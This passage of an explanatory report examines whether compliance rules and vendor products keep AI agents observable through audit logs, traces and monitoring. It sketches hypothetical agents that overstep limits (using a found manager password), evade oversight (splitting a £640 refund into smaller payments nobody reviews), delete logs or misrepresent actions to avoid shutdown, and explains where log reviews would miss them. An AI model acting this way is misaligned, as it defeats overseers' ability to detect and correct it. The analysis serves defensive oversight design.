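# Audit logs for AI agents: whether compliance demands keep agents observable

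## What an audit log of an AI agent is, and the two questions it raises

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by taking actions through software tools, with little or no human input between steps. An audit log is a time-ordered record of who or what took each action, on which system and with what result, that an organisation keeps so others can check it later. Such logs are much older than AI agents. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an *audit log* as a chronological record of system activities, while an *audit trail* must also let someone reconstruct how an event came about, from its start to its result. Banks, hospitals, public bodies and other regulated buyers (organisations whose sector's laws require them to keep records and control access) now want such records for the agents they use.

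### The entries that one refund leaves

A fictional bank uses an agent to handle refunds. A customer complains that a shop charged her card twice for £240. Joan Marsh, a clerk in the disputes team, gives the case to the agent. The agent reads the customer's file, calls a payment tool to send back £240, and marks the case closed in the case database. Each action passes through a gateway, the bank's own software between the agent and its tools. The gateway writes one log entry per action.

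| Field | Reading the file | Making the payment | Updating the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 10:14:02 | 10:14:09 | 10:14:11 |
| Request number | 5520 | 5520 | 5520 |
| Agent identity | refunds-agent-07 | refunds-agent-07 | refunds-agent-07 |
| Person on whose authority it acted | J. Marsh | J. Marsh | J. Marsh |
| Tool | customer-file reader | payment tool | case database |
| Parameters | customer 88213 | £240 to account ending 4471 | case 5520, status "refunded" |
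| Access decision | allowed | allowed, under £500 limit | allowed |
| Result | file received | payment accepted | change saved |
| Model version | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

The two identity fields let a later investigator tell an agent's actions from the user's own. According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), systems often log a call that an agent makes for a user exactly as if the user had made it. Marsh would then appear to have sent the £240 herself. The paper's remedy is a credential that names both the person and the agent, so that the gateway can record both. Linking an action to a particular agent, and to the person or body on whose authority it acted, is called attribution.

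Parameters are the details that give an action its effect, here the amount and the recipient. Logs can easily omit them. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, drafted rules for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. The July text of the IETF (2026) draft requires every audit event to record seven things: the agent, the person or system it acts for, the tool, the requested action with the decision to allow or refuse it, the time with a request number, any risk assessment behind the decision, and any later withdrawal of access. An IETF working group has since adopted the draft and replaced it with a successor. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) notes that the successor's seven fields leave out parameters such as a payment's recipient, which the security project OWASP asks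 organisations to log. So the bank could meet the minimum with an entry showing that refunds-agent-07 made a payment at 10:14:09 and that the gateway allowed it, but not the amount or the recipient.

Parameters often contain private data, which is a reason not to log them directly. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) suggests logging a hash of them instead, a short fingerprint that a program computes from the content. An investigator who already suspects a particular payment can compute its fingerprint and check for a match, but the hashes are little help to one who doesn't yet suspect anything.

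The July draft's minimum also omits the result and the model version. An older NIST rule for audit records in general, reproduced on Tarleton State University's *AU-3* page, requires the outcome of each event. For agents, it also matters whose version of the outcome is recorded. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes separate fields for the action the model proposed, the command that ran and the outcome that followed, and it excludes the agent's own interpretation from the outcome field. For a refund, that field would contain the payment tool's "accepted" response rather than the agent's message that it has refunded the customer.

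*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose chat assistant steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. When the complaint arrives months later, the bank needs to know which version of the model was live on the day of the chat, which prompt templates and settings it ran with, and who approved the release. In many organisations those facts are scattered across configuration files and email threads. The paper's audit trail therefore covers changes to the system and the approvals behind them, as well as individual actions.

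### Logs, traces and monitoring

The audit log is a selection from the trace, which is the full record of one agent run. The trace includes inputs, model outputs, tool calls, tool results and, if someone keeps it, the reasoning. OpenTelemetry, an open project that standardises how software records its own operation, gives an example in which a user asks about the weather in Paris, the model calls a weather tool with "Paris" as the location, and the tool returns "rainy, 57°F". The trace contains the wording of the question, the call and the result. For the refund, a trace would contain Marsh's instruction, the whole customer file as the model received it, and whatever the model wrote before it called the payment tool.

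Traces show more but are harder to keep, because they take more storage and each one is another copy of customers' data. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) proposes dividing the material by reader. Developers can have detailed trajectories and errors, while auditors need policy versions, credentials, model versions and a list of the times someone overrode a control. That seems sensible for ordinary audits, but an auditor looking for something subtle may have to ask for material that auditors don't normally see.

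Logging is also separate from monitoring. A monitor is a person, rule or model that examines records or live activity and flags what looks wrong. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out that real-time monitoring does not require anyone to store logs. They compare this to a messaging app, where a filter can delete a harmful message at once whether or not the company keeps the chat. The bank could likewise use a rule to block payments to unfamiliar accounts without keeping any records. It could also keep every log entry for years without anyone reading one. A live monitor can catch only what is recognisable at that moment, and Chan and colleagues note that slow or widely spread harms may call for logs that outlast the agent that caused them.

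A log can record an agent's reasoning as well as its actions. The table above shows a payment but not the reason for it. Many models write out their reasoning, known as the chain of thought, before they answer or act, and an organisation can save that text. TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs*, an article for corporate security chiefs, lists "model reasoning" among the fields to log, next to timestamps and user names, but it is a different kind of information. The gateway records that a payment took place, whereas the reasoning is the agent's own account of itself.

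*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a way to check an agent's account of its work against its actions. The agent writes files that set out its plans, steps and conclusions, while three independent programs record its tool calls, commands and file changes respectively. After the session, another program compares the two records and scores the fidelity of the agent's account. The agent cannot write this score itself. The comparison would catch an agent that reports a step it never took, but not one that gives a false reason for a step it did take, because none of the three programs observes reasons.

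Observability is how well outsiders can work out what an agent did, and why, from the records it leaves. They can work out what it did much better than why it did it.

### Why access controls come with the log

Access controls are the rules that decide which tools and data an agent may use, and within what limits. In the example, they let refunds-agent-07 pay out up to £500 and block anything larger. Vendors tend to sell access controls together with logs because software that enforces a limit must check every request, and can log each one with little extra work. The log entry can include the decision. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends that it show which rule matched and whether a person had given approval.

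Logging and access controls also make up for each other's limits. FINOS's *Agent Decision Audit and Explainability*, part of a risk framework for financial firms, classes logging as a "detective control", meaning that it helps people find out what happened but prevents nothing by itself. Access controls prevent actions, but only those their designer thought to forbid. They also protect the log, since an agent with permission to edit it could erase its own entries. For that reason, designers favour tamper-evident logs, which let anyone detect a later change to an entry.

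Loose access controls also make a log less informative. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, describes a scenario close to the bank's. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses, and through it changes contracts and approves payments. No alert goes off, and the audit logs "appear legitimate", because a trusted agent had permission for everything it did. With tighter limits, the logs would have shown some of those requests as refused.

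### The argument about commerce

Companies that sell agents improve them mostly where customers complain. Customers notice when an agent is slow, keeps stopping to ask permission or makes crude mistakes, and they pay for a version that does less of this. But some of these faults make the agent easier to oversee. An agent that stops to ask whether it may send £240 gives Marsh a chance to check the payment, and a clerk can follow an agent that works at a clerk's pace. Fixing such a fault also removes the safeguard. This can happen without anyone being careless, if the customer who pays for the fix does not weigh the lost oversight against the benefits.

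The pressure that weakens other safeguards may strengthen observability, because vendors' customers ask for it. The bank has to answer customers who dispute refunds, and regulators whose rules may require it to keep records. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues that consumers are unlikely to entrust agents with consequential activities without visibility, which would give vendors their own reason to provide it. The paper also notes that agents have an advantage over human employees because designers can make them produce detailed records of their work automatically.

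Compliance demands may not keep agents observable, partly because some customers want fewer records. Chan and colleagues found that providers already offer business customers services that log neither inputs nor outputs. This is usually called zero data retention, meaning the provider agrees not to store a customer's prompts and outputs after processing them. A bank might well want to keep complete records itself while the provider keeps none, so it matters who holds the log as well as whether one exists.

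The other doubt is whether the bank can judge the records it buys. It buys them to settle disputes, repair malfunctions and satisfy auditors, and it soon finds out if they fail at those jobs. But it gets almost no feedback on whether they would reveal an agent that was hiding something. On an ordinary day, a log that could reveal this looks the same as one that couldn't, so the bank has little reason to pay more for the better log.

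This leaves two questions. The first is whether commerce strengthens observability. Log volume will grow anyway as agents do more work, so the comparison should be with what providers (the companies that supply agents) and deployers (the organisations that use them) would record without pressure from customers. The second is whether the resulting records would expose an agent that was trying not to be noticed. Commerce could easily strengthen observability without producing records that would expose such an agent.

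### Mistaken, reckless and evasive agents

An agent can send the bank's money to the wrong place in three different ways. A mistaken agent confuses two customers with similar names and pays the wrong one. When the payment tool rejects a £640 refund, a reckless agent pushes it through with a manager's password it found in a file. It breaks a rule to finish the job but doesn't hide this, and the log shows that it used the manager's password. An evasive agent deliberately hides what it is doing from its overseers. It might split the £640 into smaller payments because it has learned that nobody reviews those, and label each one as a routine refund.

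The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners similarly distinguish misread instructions and "specification gaming" from deception, where an agent misrepresents its actions to avoid shutdown or conceals a vulnerability it has found. Specification gaming means meeting the literal terms of a goal in a way its author did not want, such as disabling security updates to keep a server running.

The distinction matters because evidence about mistaken agents is by far the easiest to collect, but it is a poor guide to how well a monitor will catch evasive ones. A mistaken agent's errors can occur anywhere, including where the log is detailed and a monitor is looking, while an evasive agent chooses its actions with the log in mind. A monitor that catches nearly all mistakes may therefore catch few evasive actions. Individual log entries also don't establish which kind of agent produced them.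 For example, two payments of £320 to one account could be a concealed £640 payment or a clumsy retry. Hijacked agents, like the one in the procurement scenario, don't fit neatly into either category because the intention to hide belongs to a human attacker. Such cases are evidence about evasion only to the extent that the attacker shaped the agent's actions to look normal.

### Five steps to detection

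A log can expose one of these agents only if the system records the act, someone keeps the record, a monitor examines it, the monitor recognises that something is wrong, and all this happens in time. The agencies' guidance includes an example of a problem at each step.

Recording fails when a tool does part of its work outside the boundary that the organisation monitors. This would happen if the bank's payment tool called another service without going through the gateway. Logs can also be lost after they are recorded. In one scenario, a malicious insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and also "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes them because its permissions allow it. The agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete them.

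Agents' logs are large, repetitive and loosely structured, and the agencies concede that this makes it hard to extract anything meaningful when examining them. In the procurement case, the log contained all the entries, but the problem went unrecognised because each entry looked like ordinary business.

Time is the hardest to recover, since agents can act faster than the people who watch them. The refund agent took nine seconds from opening the file to closing the case. If Marsh reads the log the next morning, she can find out where the money went and perhaps ask for it back, but she can no longer stop the payment.

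## What laws, regulators and standards require to be recorded

Much of the demand for agents' logs comes from rules that predate agents. US hospitals have had to log activity in electronic patient records since 2005, and US stockbrokers were keeping business correspondence for regulators long before that. These rules apply to agents because agents work inside the systems the rules cover. The European Union's AI Act is the most prominent law to require logs from AI systems specifically, but those duties do not begin until December 2027. A bank that asks a vendor for agent logs in 2026 is therefore mostly complying with older rules or preparing for later ones.

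### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires logs only from AI systems that it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires such a system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. The logs should help to identify situations where the system may present a risk or has changed substantially since its original assessment. They should also support post-market monitoring, which is the provider's continuing study of how its product performs after sale, and let the deployer monitor the system in use.

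Article 12 lists required log fields for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out faces in a crowd. Its logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. For every other high-risk system, the provider must decide which events are relevant to the three purposes. An agent that assesses loan applications would need a log, but Article 12 does not specify whether each entry must include the tool, the parameters or the model version.

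Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires systems to be built so that they can log. Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26 requires deployers, to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions keep these logs with the records that financial services law already requires.

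The words about control matter when a customer has a zero data retention agreement, because the record depends on what the deployer's own systems collected. Six months is also short for some disputes. In Ojewale and colleagues' mortgage case, a bank that kept logs for only the minimum period might already have deleted the log by the time the complaint arrived. Data protection law gives the bank a reason to delete the log, since organisations should not keep personal data longer than they need it.

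### Which agents count as high-risk

The EU AI Act classifies an agent by its purpose, and hardly at all by its freedom or access. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows two routes into the high-risk class. One covers products that need an outside safety assessment under certain EU laws, such as many medical devices, and AI systems that serve as safety components in them. The other covers the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring, credit scoring, decisions on public benefits and emergency patient triage.

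The fictional bank's refund agent probably falls outside both, while an agent that scored loan applicants would fall under Annex III. An Annex III system can be exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares material for an assessment. The provider makes this judgement itself, but must document it and register the system. A system that profiles people, meaning it automatically evaluates their personal characteristics or behaviour, is never exempt. Many customer-facing agents in Annex III areas should therefore still be covered.

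The 2026 amendment also narrowed the product route. A system used solely for user assistance, service efficiency or automation no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A hospital's appointment-booking agent, for example, would normally not count as one.

The EU AI Act's logging requirement leaves out some of the agents with the widest access. A coding agent may fall outside it even with credentials for a bank's live systems, because writing software is not an Annex III use. General-purpose agents are harder to classify, because classification depends on the intended purpose, which the provider defines in its own instructions and sales materials. If a bank uses such an agent to score borrowers, Article 25 makes the bank the provider of a high-risk system. The bank must then ensure that a product it didn't build has adequate logging.

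The amended law mentions agents by name in a new annex, which lists codes for the kinds of AI system that an inspection body may assess. One code covers emerging technologies "including Agentic AI". The code determines which bodies are qualified to assess these systems but adds no logging requirements.

### The postponement

The high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for products. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. According to the amendment's preamble, the dates moved because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late, which had made compliance more burdensome than lawmakers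 expected.

The Act also exempts systems already in use when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly after that date. A bank could put a loan agent into service in November 2027 and would not have to keep logs under the Act until the agent's design changed significantly. Providers often replace the model inside an agent, so how long the exemption lasts will depend largely on whether regulators treat a new model as a significant design change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not they change.

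EU financial firms already have a separate logging duty under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025 and covers their computer systems in general. DORA requires mechanisms that promptly detect anomalous activity, and its detailed rules require firms to decide which events to log, set a retention period and protect the logs against tampering and deletion. It covers the refund agent and the coding agent as well as the loan agent, because all three run on the bank's systems. For an EU bank, DORA is probably the more important law for agent logs today.

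### Health records and card payments

In the US, the Security Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) binds hospitals and other healthcare providers, health insurers, and the vendors that handle electronic patient data for them. Its audit controls standard requires "mechanisms that record and examine activity" in systems that contain such data. A separate provision requires regular review of audit logs, access reports and reports that track security incidents. An AI agent opening a patient's chart in one of these systems counts as activity, so the rule applies even though it doesn't mention AI.

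The Security Rule does not list the fields a log entry must contain, and it requires organisations to review logs "regularly" without setting an interval. Its six-year retention period covers written policies and records of actions that the rule requires organisations to document, but does not clearly extend to raw logs. The rule does require a unique identifier for each user, but if a hospital lets an agent work under a nurse's login, the identifier does not distinguish the agent's actions from the nurse's.

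In January 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services proposed a stricter version of the rule. It would require real-time monitoring for signs of unauthorised people or activity, with alerts to staff. The proposal was still pending at the end of 2025, so the duties described here come from the existing rule.

The most detailed of the older rules is the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which is an industry standard, not a law. The PCI Security Standards Council, founded by the major card networks, writes it. Businesses that store, process or transmit card data accept it through their contracts with banks and card networks. Its logging rules, in Requirement 10, require each entry to identify the user, the type of event, its time and origin, whether it succeeded, and the data or system it affected.

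Requirement 10 also requires businesses to keep log entries for twelve months, with the latest three months immediately available. They must protect logs from modification, back them up promptly to a central server, and use software that detects changes to existing entries. Someone must review the logs of card systems and other critical systems at least daily, and since 31 March 2025 that review has had to use automated tools.

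The requirement is still written for human users. The events it lists include access to card data by individual users and actions by individuals with administrator rights. An agent usually runs on an application account, which several agents may share. The business must still log activity on its card systems, but an entry might identify only the shared account, leaving it unclear which agent acted and for whom.

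### Stockbrokers' books and records

Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 17a-3 lists the records that US broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or themselves, must create. For each customer order, these include the terms, the time and the person who entered or accepted it. Rule 17a-4 sets retention periods, generally three years for orders and communications and six for the main ledgers. Firms must store electronic records in a form that cannot be rewritten or erased, or keep a complete time-stamped history of changes from which they can recreate the original.

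Sidley's *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking* explains that firms must retain all communications relating to their "business as such", a phrase the rule has used since 1961 without defining it. How much of an agent's trace must be kept depends on how that phrase is read. An agent's email to a customer about a trade would almost certainly qualify, but its tool calls and chain of thought are much harder to describe as communications. The Daily Upside's *Should the SEC Ease the Communications Rule?* reports that SIFMA, a securities industry trade group, wants the SEC to exclude AI-generated meeting transcripts because it says they aren't true communications. The same argument would apply at least as well to text that a model writes for itself.

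Regulators have enforced the communications rule with large penalties. Sidley counts more than $1.1 billion imposed by the SEC and the industry regulator FINRA since 2022 over messages on unapproved channels. SIFMA counts more than $2.2 billion from nearly 100 SEC settlements over record storage under the Biden administration. But the SEC now plans to narrow the record-keeping rules for broker-dealers and investment advisers, and it labels both projects deregulatory. Corso (2026), in *SEC Eyes Updates To Recordkeeping Rules For Advisers*, reported on 30 November that the SEC had told the White House it could soon propose the change for advisers.

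The SEC is loosening some recordkeeping rules, but two of its proposals would still require detailed records. Mondaq's *Recordkeeping In The Blockchain Era* describes a September 2026 proposal for transfer agents, the companies that maintain official lists of who owns a security. Those that keep the list on a blockchain would need an audit trail for each user and controls against unauthorised changes. In November the SEC also proposed to take over the Consolidated Audit Trail, a central database of orders and trades in US markets. According to National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*, firms would report substantially the same information as now, keep their clocks synchronised, and retain their own records of the information for at least three years.

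The SEC seems to be cutting back records of what people write to each other while preserving records of transactions. For agents, this favours evidence of what they did over evidence of why they did it. The central database has an advantage over a firm's own log because the firm does not control it. If an agent deleted its employer's copy of an order, regulators would still have theirs.

### What FINRA has told firms about agents

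FINRA, which supervises broker-dealers under the SEC's oversight, has addressed agents more directly than most regulators. The annual report it published on 9 December 2025 was its first to discuss the risks of AI agents, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). FINRA (2025) warns that complicated, multi-step reasoning can make an agent's outcomes "difficult to trace or explain". It also warns that agents may exceed their authority, and that a poorly designed reward function (the score that training teaches a model to maximise) could lead an agent to make decisions that harm investors.

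FINRA states that its report creates no new requirements. It says firms "may wish to consider" how to track agents' actions and decisions, how to monitor their access to systems, and where to put a person in the process. For generative AI in general, it suggests that monitoring may include storing prompts and outputs, and recording which model version was used and when.

A firm that ignores the advice could still breach existing rules. FINRA's *GenAI* guidance explains that rules on supervision and record-keeping apply to AI as they do to any other tool, and Rule 3110 requires a "reasonably designed" supervisory system. An examiner who found that a firm couldn't reconstruct its agent's trades could bring a case under that rule. In January 2026, InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* described strong logging and audit capabilities as emerging baseline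 expectations, even without formal rule changes.

FINRA has published little more on the subject since. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert repeated the list of risks and described the kinds of agent firms were beginning to explore, including some that execute trades and others that watch trading for manipulation. In June 2026 FINRA listed 23 priorities for rules and guidance, and none concerned AI agents. If the next annual report follows last year's timetable, it will appear in the second week of December 2026.

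### Technical standards and voluntary frameworks

Article 12 leaves so much open that technical standards will largely determine what an adequate log contains in the EU. The two relevant standards are ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, and its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, which also covers transparency and human oversight. Both are voluntary, but once the EU cites a European standard in its Official Journal, providers that follow it are presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act, which gives them a strong reason to follow it.

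*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and that prEN 18229-1 was at the enquiry stage, when national bodies comment and vote. The catalogue entry for the November 2025 draft, *Artificial intelligence* (ISO/IEC, 2025), gives June 2027 as the publication date for the European edition. That would leave providers less than six months before the first high-risk duties begin.

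The draft makes risk the basis for deciding which events to log. It groups the triggers for a log entry under normal operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. Examples include software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, users' requests and their outcomes, and changes in a model's behaviour over time. None of the headings names an agent's tool calls, although the draft lists communication between an AI system and its components as a possible source. A provider has to explain and justify its criteria for relevant events, so an auditor can at least challenge them.

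Its introduction concedes that developers can't fully know what is worth logging until a system is running. This is a particular problem when agents are evasive, because a provider that chooses which events to log based on known risks will tend to leave out those that matter only in a kind of failure it hasn't yet seen.

The draft requires an organisation to identify its own requirements for log integrity. It lists checks for tampering only as something that logging can include. It also has a clause on monitoring the logging component for anomalies, which could help if an agent interfered with the software that records it.

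The US has no equivalent to Article 12, but NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, covers logs in detail. It is compulsory for federal agencies and voluntary for most other organisations. Besides specifying what audit records must contain, it requires agencies to review them for signs of inappropriate or unusual activity and to protect them from unauthorised change or deletion. Each agency decides how often to review the records and how long to keep them.

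NIST is adapting this catalogue to AI. In August 2025 it announced a series of "control overlays", which are selections of controls tailored to a particular technology, including overlays for single agents and for multi-agent systems. In a February 2026 concept paper on agent identity, NIST sought advice on how to log agents' actions verifiably and tie them to a person's authorisation. The paper gathers ideas for a project and is not binding.

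Singapore's government launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework, which is also voluntary, recommends limiting what agents can access, making named people accountable for them, and monitoring them after deployment. Most documents written specifically about agents are currently advisory, and the binding rules were written for other purposes.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What they must record | How long | Must anyone read it? | Protection from tampering | In force |
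|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems | Events relevant to risk, post-market monitoring and operation | At least 6 months | Deployer must monitor operation, with no set schedule for reading logs | None specified for logs | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (products) |
| DORA | EU financial firms | Events the firm identifies | Firm decides | Yes, to detect anomalous activity | Yes | January 2025 |
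| HIPAA Security Rule | US healthcare providers, insurers and their vendors | Activity in systems with electronic patient data | No clear period for logs; 6 years for required documentation | Yes, "regularly" | None specified for logs | April 2005 |
| PCI DSS, Requirement 10 | Businesses that handle card data, by contract | User, event, time, origin, outcome, affected data | 12 months | Yes, daily for critical systems | Yes | Current version June 2024; automated review since March 2025 |
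| SEC Rules 17a-3 and 17a-4 | US broker-dealers | Orders, ledgers, business communications | Generally 3 or 6 years | Yes, under FINRA's supervision rule | Yes | Long-standing; current terms for electronic records since 2023 |
| NIST SP 800-53 | US federal agencies | Event, time, place, source, outcome, identity | Agency decides | Yes, for unusual activity | Yes | Current revision 2020 |
| FINRA's annual report | Nobody | Suggests prompts, outputs and model version | Not specified | Suggests ongoing monitoring | Not specified | Guidance, December 2025 |
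| ISO/IEC 24970, draft | Nobody directly | Events selected by risk | Provider documents its policy | Provider recommends how often to monitor | Organisation identifies its own needs | Not final in June 2026 |

### Which rules require someone to look

The SEC's books-and-records rules exist mainly so that an examiner can later establish what a firm did and who was responsible. The biometric fields in Article 12 have a similar purpose, since they include the people who verified each match. Such records can be valuable once somebody suspects a problem, but keeping them doesn't oblige anyone to look for problems.

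Several other rules require searching logs, but mostly for intruders. A daily review of card systems is good at catching repeated failed logins, changed credentials or a log that has stopped. If the refund agent split the £640 refund into two payments of £320, the review would find two successful, authorised requests. A well-designed monitor might detect two refunds to one account within a minute, but Requirement 10 doesn't require that check. HIPAA's requirement is even looser, because it doesn't specify what a reviewer should look for.

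The AI Act's oversight provisions seem better suited to catching an agent's mistakes than its hidden behaviour. Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", and Article 26 requires deployers to monitor a system according to the provider's instructions. Deployers who have reason to think the system presents a risk must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. These rules would help with an agent that starts rejecting qualified borrowers, but much less with one that does something else while its visible performance stays normal, particularly as the provider who wrote the instructions may not have expected this.

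Rules on financial crime come closer to being designed for an opponent who knows about the checks. US banks and brokers must have procedures that can reasonably be expected to detect suspicious transactions, and a well-known warning sign is a customer who splits payments to stay below a reporting threshold. FINRA's supervision rule also requires brokers to look for insider trading and manipulation in the firm's own accounts. That would cover an agent that manipulated prices through such an account, although the rule wasn't written for agents. But this monitoring looks for particular offences in transaction data, so it would probably miss an agent that concealed a flaw in code it wrote or copied files it didn't need.

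An auditor can fairly easily confirm that a bank has twelve months of logs and that someone reviews them each day, but finding out whether the reviewer would notice something hidden requires a test. DORA requires a similar test for financial firms that regulators select. At least every three years, these firms must let testers imitate real attackers against their live systems without the knowledge of the staff who defend them. A bank could use this test to find out whether its staff would notice an agent covering its tracks, but DORA does not require that.

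## What agent products record and how much firms keep

Most rules in force let organisations decide what their logs contain, but organisations rarely design the entries themselves. They buy an agent whose vendor has already decided which events it can record and under whose name, then choose among the available settings.

### Four products compared

Microsoft comes closest to logging agents without any effort from the customer. If an organisation has auditing switched on, Microsoft automatically logs the activity of its Copilot assistants, which work inside Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. Each entry includes who started the interaction, when and where it happened, the files and emails Copilot opened, and any agents involved. Microsoft keeps the entries for 180 days by default, slightly less than the six months the EU AI Act will require for high-risk systems.

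Copilot's prompts and responses are stored separately from its audit entries. Microsoft's *Apply retention policies to Copilot prompts and responses* explains that copies are kept in Exchange mailboxes, some in hidden folders, and follow the organisation's retention policies. An investigator may need the audit entry to learn that Copilot opened a salary file and the mailbox copy to learn what the employee had asked for, but the two can expire at different times.

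Some Copilot audit entries have also lacked details of the files Copilot had read, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Blocks Graph Access to Non-IPM Folders*, which says Microsoft fixed this after someone reported it to its security response centre. An auditor with only those entries would probably not have known that anything was missing.

OpenAI's Compliance Platform gives organisations on ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu plans access to logs that OpenAI describes as append-only, meaning entries can be added but not changed. OpenAI keeps the logs for 30 days, so a customer that wants a longer history must keep downloading them. For Codex, the company's coding agent, OpenAI's *Governance* lists prompts, responses, the user, the time and the model. Elastic, whose software imports these logs, also lists Codex's tool calls. For the agents that businesses build inside ChatGPT, Elastic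 lists runs, memory access and calls to connected services.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, provides an audit log that shows who did what and when but contains no prompts or responses. To get those, customers need the Compliance API, which lets their own software fetch conversations and agent transcripts. Anthropic's *Visibility*, a lesson for administrators, explains that some records, including transcripts of agent sessions on employees' computers, exist only if the customer has switched this API on. A firm that switches it on in June can't recover transcripts of those sessions from May.

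Anthropic keeps these transcripts for six years by default, but for no more than 30 days in organisations that have enabled its settings for US health privacy law. A hospital that uses those settings has to export the transcripts if it needs a longer history.

Amazon's AgentCore is a service for running agents that customers build themselves. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lists only metrics (numerical measurements of how the software is running) as data the service itself provides for the agent and the gateway. Customers must complete a one-time setup to view traces and a further step to trace an agent's memory. In July 2026 AWS began sending an agent's traces, prompts and logs to a single place. Developers debugging an agent previously had to look in separate places, according to Jinno (2026) in *I tried out the new feature where Amazon Bedrock AgentCore trace spans*.

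Developers need traces to fix agents, so some logging would exist even without regulated buyers. Compliance also requires things that debugging usually doesn't, such as long retention, protection from changes and access for people outside the development team.

| Product | What the record contains | What the customer must do | Default retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot | User, time, files opened, agents involved | Have auditing switched on | 180 days |
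| ChatGPT Enterprise, including Codex | Prompts, responses, tool calls, user, model | Download the logs to keep them longer | 30 days |
| Claude Enterprise, agent sessions on users' computers | Prompts, responses, tool calls and results, user, model | Switch on the Compliance API | 6 years, or 30 days with health privacy settings |
| Amazon AgentCore | Metrics, and traces after setup | Set up trace viewing and enable memory tracing | Customer's own settings |

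### What a transcript leaves out

Claude's transcripts contain much more than the seven fields in the IETF draft. They include the inputs to each tool call, which for a refund would cover the amount and recipient. But according to Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts*, they omit images, PDFs, tool definitions and the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions the model receives before the user's first message. They also cut each tool input to 10,000 bytes unless the reviewer asks for more, so a monitor using the default would receive only the beginning of a long script.

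A larger omission arises because Anthropic builds the transcript from the requests that reach its servers. The transcript therefore shows what Claude received and returned, "not what occurred on the device". Suppose an employee asks Claude to tidy a folder, and Claude runs a program already on the laptop. The transcript contains the command and any text the program returns. If the program also copies files to an outside server without reporting it, the transcript does not show the copying.

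Customers can partly fill this gap with software that monitors the computer itself. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* describes a feature, still in testing, for Cowork, the company's agent for office work. It lets a firm run its usual security sensor inside the virtual machine where the agent's code runs. The sensor records activity that never reaches Anthropic, but it doesn't cover Cowork sessions that run in the cloud. Together, the sensor's record and the log of tool calls are much stronger evidence than either alone, because to hide misbehavior an agent would have to make both its tool calls and its effects on the machine look ordinary.

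### Whose name is on the action

The fictional bank's log had separate fields for refunds-agent-07 and for Joan Marsh. Anthropic's transcripts come fairly close to separating the person from the agent in this way. They tie each session to a user ID and label each message as coming from the user's side or the model's, with the model's version, so a reviewer can usually distinguish what the user typed from what the agent did.

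Other organisations' logs are less helpful. When Cowork uses its built-in browser, the traffic comes from the employee's computer, and Anthropic acknowledges that it looks that way to websites. If the agent changed a delivery address on a supplier's website, the supplier's log would show the change coming from Marsh's computer. The bank, unlike the supplier, could still match the time of the change against the bank's own transcript.

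Service accounts, which belong to software instead of a person, have the opposite problem. Anthropic's Claude Tag lets employees assign tasks to Claude in Slack, a workplace messaging service. According to Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork*, a vendor's guide, Claude acts in channels through its own service accounts, and its access depends on the channel, not on who is asking. A connected database would correctly log Claude's account, but an investigator would have to check the Slack conversation to find out which of perhaps forty channel members made the request.

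Software often identifies itself with an API key, a secret string that works like a password. In August 2026, Anthropic introduced keys tied to a particular person or service account, partly to help administrators track usage more easily, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*. It still supports the older keys, which belong to a shared workspace. An agent that uses Marsh's personal key still appears in the log as Marsh. A key tied to a service account that only one agent uses would identify the agent, but the firm would have to record separately who gave it the task.

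### Agents that arrived before their logs

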